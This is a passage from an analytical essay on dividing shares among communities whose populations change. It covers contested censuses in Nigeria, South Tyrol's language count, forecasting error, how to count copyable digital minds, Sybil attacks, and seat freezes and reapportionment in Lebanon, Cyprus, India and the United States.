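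Local people could also gain from a distorted count. One man, repeating his father's account, told Serra and Jerven that before the 1963 census, Lagos residents had vandalised public taps and moved tombstones back onto a playground that had once been a cemetery. Apparently they hoped the enumerators would report a neighbourhood short of amenities.

The military government suppressed the next census, in 1973, which had put the North at 64.4% of the population. The 1963 figures therefore remained the official basis until 1991. Before the 1991 count, the government announced that it would not use the results for the coming elections, which lowered the stakes. The 2006 census left out questions about ethnicity and religion and used satellite positioning, but people still disputed it. PRB's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results* quotes the census chairman's complaint that prominent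 people and organisations in several states had decided their states' populations "to the decimal point" before the count began.

Nigeria has not held a census since 2006. The government indefinitely postponed the one planned for 2023 after officials had spent nearly ₦200 billion on preparations and bought more than 760,000 digital devices, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026). In August 2026 the chairman of the Northern Christian Association asked for the next census to include a question about religion, because there are no official figures on the country's religious makeup (Hassan-Wuyo, *Religious population claims*, 2026).

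The demographer Paul Olusanya argued in the 1980s that poverty and illiteracy would have spoiled Nigeria's data even without rivalry. But better equipment and outside inspectors didn't produce a figure that the losing side would accept.

### South Tyrol's sealed envelopes

South Tyrol, an Italian province of about half a million people, divides public jobs and funding among German, Italian and Ladin speakers in proportion to their numbers. (Ladin is a Romance language of the Alps.) This arrangement rests on an autonomy statute from 1972, and its counts have caused far less trouble than Nigeria's. Carlà, Engl and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Report*, explain that residents make two separate declarations:

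- In an anonymous count, every resident Italian citizen declares for one of the three groups, and people who belong to none of them attach themselves to one. Paper forms go into a sealed envelope. Under the rules printed on ASTAT's *Formblatt A2*, the statistics office's form, any signature or identifying mark makes the declaration invalid.
- In a personal declaration, which people lodge at the court, they state their own group for purposes such as applying for a public job. A change takes effect only after a waiting period.

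The anonymous count sets the size of each group's share, and the personal declaration decides who may claim from it. Somebody who changes groups to get a job therefore doesn't enlarge the new group's share. Leaders can't pay people to join the way Iceland's Zuists did, because they can't check what anyone declared in the count. But nobody else can check either, so a person could declare as German in the count and as Italian in the personal declaration at the court.

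The 2024 count received 450,373 valid declarations: 68.61% from German speakers, 26.98% from Italian speakers and 4.41% from Ladin speakers. Since 2011, the German share had fallen by 0.80 percentage points and the Italian share had risen by 0.92, according to *Italiener legen im Pustertal zu*, a local news report on stol.it. The province's governor took the similarity to the 2011 result as proof that the autonomy works well, but it may only show that the groups grow at similar rates. No group has yet had to accept a large loss because of a count.

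The count also leaves out foreign residents. Istat's *Focus Censimento Popolazione Alto Adige 2024* (2026) reports that their number rose by 1,971, or 3.5%, in 2024, which implies a total of roughly 58,000, nearly three times the size of the Ladin group. Another 1,966 foreigners became Italian citizens that year and will have to choose a group if they still live there at the next count. Children under 14 can be missing too, since ASTAT's *Formblatt B* lets parents from different groups skip the declaration if they can't agree on a group.

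Even a well-established count needs continuing political support. When Italy abolished its ten-yearly census, the language count lost its legal basis, and the government in Rome had to approve a special provision to restore it, according to stol.it.

### How forecast errors grow

The parties could avoid repeated counts by using a forecast to fix the shares for each future year, but small forecasting errors compound. If forecasters expect 2.1 children per woman in B, roughly the replacement rate, and the true figure is 2.4, B will be 71% larger than forecast after four generations and 3.8 times the forecast size after ten.

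Errors about switching multiply with errors about births. Suppose the forecasters get the birth rate of 2.4 right and expect 90% of B's children to stay, so that B grows from 40 members to 53 after ten generations. If only 80% stay and nobody joins from outside, B would shrink to 16. If those who leave join A, the forecast of A's size would also be too low.

*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a report from the US National Research Council, examined past forecasts of national populations. The average error was about 5% after five years and 17% after thirty. Forecasts of the world total were more accurate, because overestimates for some countries offset underestimates for others. An agreement about shares can't benefit from this offsetting, because shares depend on the differences between groups.

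Forecasts of the size of religious and ethnic groups can also be wrong about religious switching, migration and birth rates. In 2015 Pew projected that people without a religion would fall from 16% of the world's population in 2010 to 13% in 2050. By Pew's newer measure, their share instead rose over the first ten years because people left their religions, though the projection for 2050 could still prove right. In Israel, forecasts from the mid-1980s could hardly have included the million or so people who later arrived from the former Soviet Union, or the eventual convergence of Jewish and Arab birth rates.

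Demographers can forecast human populations reasonably well because most of the adults of the next twenty years are already alive and birth rates usually change slowly. Neither is true of minds that people can copy. Shiller estimates that there will be hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050. In a population that includes 9.7 billion humans, digital minds would make up 0.003% if the true number is a thousand times lower than 300 million, and 97% if it is a thousand times higher.

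The number of copies also depends on the agreement, because B will make more if the parties reward it for doing so. It could exceed any forecast in an afternoon. The parties could base B's share on the forecast anyway, but then they have negotiated a schedule of fixed shares, and they can learn little from the forecast about what those shares should be.

### What counts as one digital mind

Suppose A has 60 humans and B consists of one program running as 1,000 separate instances at 100 times human speed. Even with a complete record of every computer, the parties still wouldn't know how many members B has.

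| Unit | B's count | A's portion of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 1 | 98.4 |
| The running instance | 1,000 | 5.7 |
| Subjective time, in human equivalents | 100,000 | 0.06 |

Bostrom and Shulman give some support to the larger numbers. They hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, and that subjective time is proportional to computing speed. They also think the quantity of experience may depend on how robustly a computer implements the mind, so some minds could count as a fraction of one. But shares may not be meant to track the quantity of experience. People don't lose a third of their vote because they sleep eight hours a day. If shares followed subjective hours, B could enlarge its share by buying faster chips, and a paused mind would count for nothing until someone restarted it.

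Counting programs has the opposite fault, because instances that have diverged would still count as one member. B could also change one line in each copy and claim a thousand programs. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, which would make a family of copies the unit. Someone would still have to decide when two copies are no longer closely related.

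Today's language models already raise the problem. A company may use one model for millions of conversations. One machine can process many of them together, and different machines can produce successive replies in the same conversation, so the number of machines doesn't give the number of conversations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether a user is talking to the model, to the hardware running it, or to something that exists only for the length of a conversation. He favours an answer tied to the conversation.

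In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch is more sceptical about lasting individuals. He warns that the companion a user seems to meet repeatedly may be an illusion. If these systems have any experience at all, he thinks it might come in brief flickers during separate bits of processing, or belong to a single subject behind all the characters the system plays. One evening's use of one model could therefore involve a single mind, one for every conversation, billions of momentary minds, or none. Birch doesn't claim to know which, and parties to an agreement could not wait for philosophers to settle it. They would have to negotiate which unit to count, and each side could work out in advance which unit would give it a larger share.

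### False identities and proof of personhood

Suppose the parties do agree on a unit, such as the running instance. They still have to check that 1,000 claimed instances aren't one instance using 1,000 names. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur examined whether participants in a network can do this for themselves, when they know each other only through messages:

1. A participant can test claimed identities by giving each of them a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth.
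2. Someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as about ρ participants, so the test has to let rich cheats through or exclude poor honest members.
3. If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, a cheat can reuse the same machine for each one, and the number of false identities has no limit.
4. Accepting newcomers whom existing members vouch for doesn't help, because once there are enough false members they can vouch for more.

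Douceur concluded that without a central trusted authority, false identities are always possible, except under conditions he considered unrealistic for a large network. An index that relied on testing members' computers would come close to dividing the pool according to each community's computing resources.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each human one identity. In a "pseudonym party", people gather in person at the same time in different places, and each receives one token. This applies the kind of simultaneous test Douceur described to people instead of computers, and it works because nobody can be in two places at once. The company World scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes that governments or other issuers give each person at most one credential, which the holder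 can use online without revealing who they are.

At best, such a scheme certifies that a living human has enrolled once with that issuer. It can't show which values the person holds or whether they still control the credential, since people could sell or lend theirs. Still, it would have stopped some abuses among humans, such as one person joining under several names.

None of these checks works for digital minds. If the parties count only people with such credentials, they exclude digital members, probably without debating it. To include them, the parties would need hardware inspections and a record of every instance. Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography may make some things easier to hide inside computers, so inspectors would need access to the systems. Both A and B would have to trust those inspectors, and communities that trusted each other's officials that much would have had less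 trouble with an ordinary census.

### One count at the start

Fixed shares need at most one headcount, so any dispute about counting is about that one. If B adds ten false names on the base date, it has 50 of 110 listed members and gets 45.5 units a year instead of 40 for as long as the agreement lasts. Under an index with a fresh count every ten years, the parties might catch the false names at the next count. A community that discounts the future at 3% a year values a permanent gain about four times as much as one that lasts ten years, so it also has more to gain from cheating under fixed shares.

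The disputed figures from Nigeria's 1963 census were meant to last a decade but stayed in force for 28 years. They became something like a base date that half the country rejected.

But one count is easier to protect than many. The parties can afford to put inspectors from both sides in every district, and they can use sealed envelopes. They can choose a date that has already passed, so that nobody can recruit or copy members to change the result, although people can still falsify old records. The definition of a member has to work only once, for people alive on that date, and if the parties sign before digital minds exist, they don't need to decide what counts as one.

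Communities can also bargain over the shares without counting anyone. Lebanon's communities have done this with their seats in parliament, and the country has held no census since 1932.

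## Which agreements last when populations shift?

Fixed shares become harder to defend as communities grow at different rates. Without a census, nobody in Lebanon could prove that the seats no longer matched the population, but it was clear which communities were growing. Indexed shares become contentious at each recount, because some community stands to lose part of its share. Four cases show both problems.

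| Case | Rule | Population change | Who wanted a new division | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1943 | Fixed: six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones | Muslims became the majority | Muslim and left-wing parties | Civil war from 1975, then equal numbers |
| Cyprus, 1960 | Fixed: 70% for Greek Cypriots, 30% for Turkish Cypriots | Almost none | Greek Cypriot leaders | Breakdown in 1963 |
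| India, 1976 | Fixed: seats per state based on the 1971 census | Northern states grew much faster | Northern politicians | Extension in 2001, another before the states now |
| United States, 1920 | Indexed, but only if Congress passed a law | Cities outgrew the countryside | Members from growing states | No new division for a decade, then an automatic one |

### Lebanon

When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed informally on the six-to-five ratio, which gave Christians 54.5% of the seats in parliament. They also agreed that the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim. The 1932 census had found a slight Christian majority, partly because officials counted emigrants, most of whom were Christian.

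Over the next thirty years Muslims had more children than Christians, and Christians were more likely to emigrate. By the 1970s most observers thought Muslims were the majority, and Christian leaders had reason to avoid a census that might confirm it. Civil war began in April 1975, and later that year an alliance led by the Druze politician Kamal Jumblatt demanded an end to religious quotas in politics.

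As early as February 1976, Lebanon's President Suleiman Frangieh announced a reform plan, backed by Syria, that would have given Christians and Muslims the same number of seats. The plan failed, and the war went on until 1990. In 1989 members of the old parliament met at Taif in Saudi Arabia and accepted the same equal division. The ratio was therefore at most part of what the parties fought over during those thirteen years. Palestinian armed groups had made Lebanon their main base, and Syria and Israel both sent in troops. The Taif agreement also moved much of the president's power to the cabinet, which mattered more to many Muslims than a few extra seats.

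The Taif Agreement replaced one fixed share with another, giving Christians half the seats in parliament. Most estimates now put Christians at about a third of Lebanese citizens, so their share of seats exceeds their share of the population by around 17 percentage points. That gap is probably wider than it was in 1975, yet the equal division has already lasted longer than the 32 years between independence and the civil war.

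One possible reason is that an equal split between two communities isn't based on their sizes, so a headcount can't show that it's wrong. The old ratio was based, at least loosely, on a Christian majority. But force also helped preserve the equal split. Syrian troops stayed until 2005, and Hezbollah, a Shia party with its own army, long had far more power than its seats gave it. The agreement also provided for a plan to abolish religious quotas, which no government has carried out.

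### Cyprus

Fixed shares failed in Cyprus before the population had time to change. At independence in 1960, Greek Cypriots made up about 77% of the population and Turkish Cypriots about 18%. The constitution gave Turkish Cypriots 30% of the seats in the House of Representatives, 30% of civil service jobs and 40% of the army. Turkish Cypriots therefore had about 1.8 times as many House seats per person as Greek Cypriots.

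The Turkish Cypriots also had vetoes. The vice-president, a Turkish Cypriot, could block decisions on foreign affairs and defence, and tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives. Nobody could legally amend the constitution's basic articles.

Greek Cypriot leaders thought the shares unfair from the start and were slow to fill the civil service quota. Turkish Cypriot members responded by blocking tax legislation. In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the vetoes and brought the shares of public jobs into line with population. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out in December. Turkish Cypriots left the government and said they had been forced out. In 1974 a coup backed by the military government in Athens led to a Turkish invasion, which divided the island.

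Indexed shares might not have done any better in Cyprus. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, so neither side was much attached to the state whose offices they were dividing. Greece, Turkey and Britain had also negotiated most of the settlement before the Cypriots signed it. The Turkish Cypriots would hardly have accepted shares based on population without some other protection. Cyprus is better evidence of what happens when one side never accepts the starting shares than of what happens when shares stay fixed as populations shift.

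### India's frozen seats

India's constitution requires each state's share of seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, to be adjusted to its population after each census. In 1976, during emergency rule, Indira Gandhi's government suspended this requirement with an amendment that froze each state's seats at the number based on the 1971 census until after the 2001 census. She was concerned that states with falling birth rates would lose seats to the others, according to *Delimitation After Defeat* (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, 2026).

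The next government repealed much of that amendment but kept the freeze (Patel 2026, *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*). In 2001 parliament extended the freeze until the first census after 2026, describing it as a way to motivate states to slow their population growth.

The states' populations still diverged, with Bihar, in the north, growing by about 215% since 1971 and Kerala, in the far south, by about 70%. In the table below, people per seat is the 2011 population given in *Issues for Consideration* (Surya and Sriram, 2026) divided by the current number of seats. The other columns use estimates by Tillin and colleagues. The first three states are northern and the last two southern.

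| State | Seats now | People per seat in 2011 | Seats by 2011 population | Seats by projected 2026 population | Seats after a uniform 50% increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 25 | 2.74 million | 30 | 31 | 38 |
| Bihar | 40 | 2.60 million | 46 | 49 | 60 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 2.50 million | 88 | 91 | 120 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 1.85 million | 32 | 29 | 59 |
| Kerala | 20 | 1.67 million | 15 | 14 | 30 |

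The northern argument is that votes should count equally, whereas a vote in Kerala carries about 1.6 times the weight of one in Rajasthan. Southern politicians answer that their states followed national policy and shouldn't lose power for it. They add that the south pays a disproportionate share of the taxes that fund transfers to poorer northern states. Tillin and colleagues describe the result as an informal balance in which the south has extra seats and the north receives extra money.

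That balance is a reasonable bargain between state governments, but it is harder to justify to a thirty-year-old in Bihar. She had no say in how many children her grandparents' generation had, and the money goes to her state's government whether or not it reaches her. The Finance Commission has also moved its tax formulas towards newer population figures, so southern states have already lost some of the protection they had when the formulas used the 1971 census.

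Each delay has increased the number of seats that a recount would move. The political scientist Alistair McMillan estimated that redividing a house of the same size by population would have moved 19 seats between states in 2001. Tillin and colleagues get 26 seats with the 2011 census and 36 with the 2026 projections. Tamil Nadu would lose seven seats on the census figures and ten on the projections.

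### The 2026 legislation

India's government tried to enlarge the Lok Sabha in April 2026. Ministers promised that no state's share would fall, but the bill didn't guarantee this and would have let parliament choose which census to use. M. K. Stalin, then chief minister of Tamil Nadu, burned a copy in protest. The bill failed despite a 298 to 230 majority, because a constitutional amendment requires two thirds of the members voting, which in this case was 352.

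By November Stalin's party, the DMK, had lost power in Tamil Nadu but still had 22 members in the Lok Sabha. According to The Avenue Mail's *Centre locks seat shares until 2051, leaving Congress out in the cold* (2026), the party would support a new bill only if Tamil Nadu kept its 7.18% of the seats and the proportions between states stayed frozen for another 25 years. The revised bill met both conditions. It gives every state 50% more seats and keeps the proportions based on the 1971 census until 2051.

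The Lok Sabha passed the bill on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, according to ABC News' *India's lower house passes landmark legislation to expand Parliament* (2026). If the DMK's members had voted against the bill rather than supporting it as their leaders had signalled, it would have fallen 12 votes short. The upper house approved it two days later by 177 votes to 65.

The new freeze is not yet law. According to IANS's *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), at least 14 of India's 28 state legislatures have to ratify the amendment before the president can sign it, and the upper house's secretariat asked them to do so only on 4 December. Reuters' *India's parliament approves landmark bills to expand legislatures, redraw electoral map* (2026) calls ratification a formality, because the governing alliance controls enough states. Until the amendment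 becomes law, the 2001 extension of the existing freeze remains in force. If ratification failed, that freeze would end when the government published the census now under way, and seats would again follow population.

The governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) agreed to a freeze that probably gives it fewer seats than a recount would, since it is strongest in the states that would gain seats. In return it gets a larger house and can reserve a third of the seats for women by the 2029 election. The Congress party, the main opposition, says the BJP will use the redrawing of boundaries within states to help itself. P. Chidambaram, one of its senior leaders, wanted the house to stay at 543 seats for another 25 years, according to IANS's *Cong seeks opposition role in delimitation panel* (2026).

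The uniform increase would not narrow the gap in representation between states. On the 2011 figures, Rajasthan would go from 2.74 million people per seat to about 1.8 million and Kerala from 1.67 million to 1.1 million, so a vote in Kerala would still carry about 1.6 times the weight of one in Rajasthan. Tillin and colleagues calculate that a house of about 775 members, instead of the roughly 824 produced by the uniform increase, could allocate seats by projected 2026 population without taking a seat from any state. But the DMK had asked for Tamil Nadu to keep its percentage of seats, which would fall in the smaller house even though the state's number of seats would not.

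Frozen shares are also harder to change because the members who vote on them hold seats allocated under the freeze. The five large southern states have 129 of the 543 seats. With everyone present, they would need 53 allies to block a constitutional amendment. If seats followed the 2026 projections, they would have 103 and need 79 allies.

### A freeze for a hundred years

A committee set up by Tamil Nadu's previous government made a much bolder proposal. The committee was formed in April 2025, under the retired Supreme Court judge Kurian Joseph, to examine relations between the states and the national government. The News Minute's *What Justice Kurian Joseph panel set up by DMK suggested* (2026) reports that it recommended keeping the freeze until 2126 or until every state's fertility rate came within a narrow band of the national average, whichever came first. The state's new government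 has since disbanded the committee.

The committee based the date partly on United Nations projections that India's population will peak at about 1.7 billion in the early 2060s and then slowly decline. It also cited a forecast that the national fertility rate will fall from 1.91 children per woman in 2021 to 1.29 by 2050. The committee seems to have thought that a recount would do less harm once states had stopped growing at such different rates.

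But equal fertility rates don't restore equal numbers of people per seat. If every state had the same rate tomorrow, Bihar would still have far more people per seat than Kerala, and its younger population would keep widening the gap for some time. Ending the freeze then would make all the seat transfers postponed since 1971 happen at once. The condition removes the worry that a state could gain seats by having more children in future, but it doesn't address the existing gap. It also lets any one state prolong the freeze, since very low fertility would put a state outside the band too.

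### The American recount that did not happen

The US Constitution requires seats in the House of Representatives to be divided among the states by population, but for more than a century Congress had to pass a law after each census to reallocate them. Congress usually enlarged the House, so that growing states could gain seats while most of the others kept theirs. But after the 1840 census, the Senate objected to a larger House, and Congress cut it from 242 seats to 232 (KPBS, 2021).

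The 1920 census was the first to show that most Americans lived in towns and cities. By then the House had 435 members, and many of them thought that was enough. At that size, eleven states would have lost a total of twelve seats. With 483 members, no state would have lost a seat, but a majority of the House voted against enlarging it, and the Senate never passed the bill to keep it at 435.

Rural members said the census was unfair to them because officials had taken it in January, when many farm workers were away, and soon after a war that had drawn people to the cities. The complaint had some merit, but they had other reasons to object. People in cities tended to oppose Prohibition and limits on immigration, so they suspected rural members of protecting both, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Reapportionment Then and Now*. Napolio and Jenkins (2023), in *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment*,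 found that party and political self-interest shaped how members voted throughout the decade, and Congress never used the 1920 figures to reallocate seats.

Congress broke the deadlock with a law in June 1929, before anyone had the results of the 1930 census. It works like this:

1. After each census, the president sends Congress the population of each state and the number of seats each would receive in a House of the existing size.
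2. Congress can pass a law of its own that divides the seats differently.
3. If it doesn't, the new figures take effect without a vote, using the mathematical method from the previous division.

Before 1929, members who expected to lose seats only had to block a law, but afterwards they had to assemble a majority for a different one. The transfer of seats after the 1930 census went through even though it moved 27 seats, more than twice as many as the 1920 census would have, and 21 states lost representation. In 1941 Congress also fixed the mathematical method, which helped its Democratic majority by giving a seat to Democratic Arkansas instead of Michigan. Kromkowski and Kromkowski (1991) note that the seats have been redivided automatically after every census since the 1929 law passed.

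The 1929 law left state legislatures almost free to draw districts with unequal populations, so rural politicians could often keep their influence within a state even when they lost it in the division of seats among states. That lasted until the Supreme Court required districts of equal population in the 1960s.

### What happens if nobody acts

What happens when the parties can't agree may matter as much as whether shares are fixed or indexed. Before 1929, the United States kept its old allocation of seats if Congress did nothing, whereas afterwards the seats were reallocated without a new law. In India the freeze had an end date, so the DMK faced a recount if parliament did nothing. That gave it a good reason to accept another 25 years of the freeze once the bill contained the guarantee it wanted. The Lebanese ratio and the Cypriot constitution had no end date, and a community that wanted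 a different division needed the consent of the community that would lose from the change. This may have made violence more likely, though two cases aren't enough to establish that.

A freeze may continue past its original end date. India's parliament extended the first freeze before it expired and has now voted to extend the second. Each extension was easier for the politicians deciding than a recount, but it left their successors a larger transfer of seats to make.

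The United States has been an easier test of automatic recounts than the worked example would be. Missouri lost more seats than any other state after 1930, going from 16 to 13 of 435, and no state had a majority to lose. In the worked example, if the pool is votes, A would go from governing to being outvoted, as Lebanese Christians expected to if seats followed population. A community facing that has reason to obstruct the count, whatever the law says about the result. Nigeria's leaders fought over their censuses for this reason, and an automatic rule would only have put the disputed figures into effect sooner. A value community might also be able to leave an agreement if its share fell, whereas a US state can't legally leave the union.

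The gap between each group's share of the seats and its share of the population doesn't predict which fixed shares fail. A standard measure of this gap is half the sum of the differences across all groups. By this measure, the gap is about 8% in India and about 17% in Lebanon today, and both arrangements are still in force. In Cyprus it was about 12%, and the arrangement failed after little more than three years.

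With so few cases, almost any difference between them could be the explanation. No foreign army in India has enforced or attacked its division of seats, its states are not armed against one another, and voters in both north and south have many loyalties besides their state. Lebanon and Cyprus had neighbours willing to send troops. An arrangement can also last because the people it disadvantages are too weak to change it. Māori had four seats for more than 120 years, which is better evidence of who controlled New Zealand's parliament than of whether four was an acceptable number.
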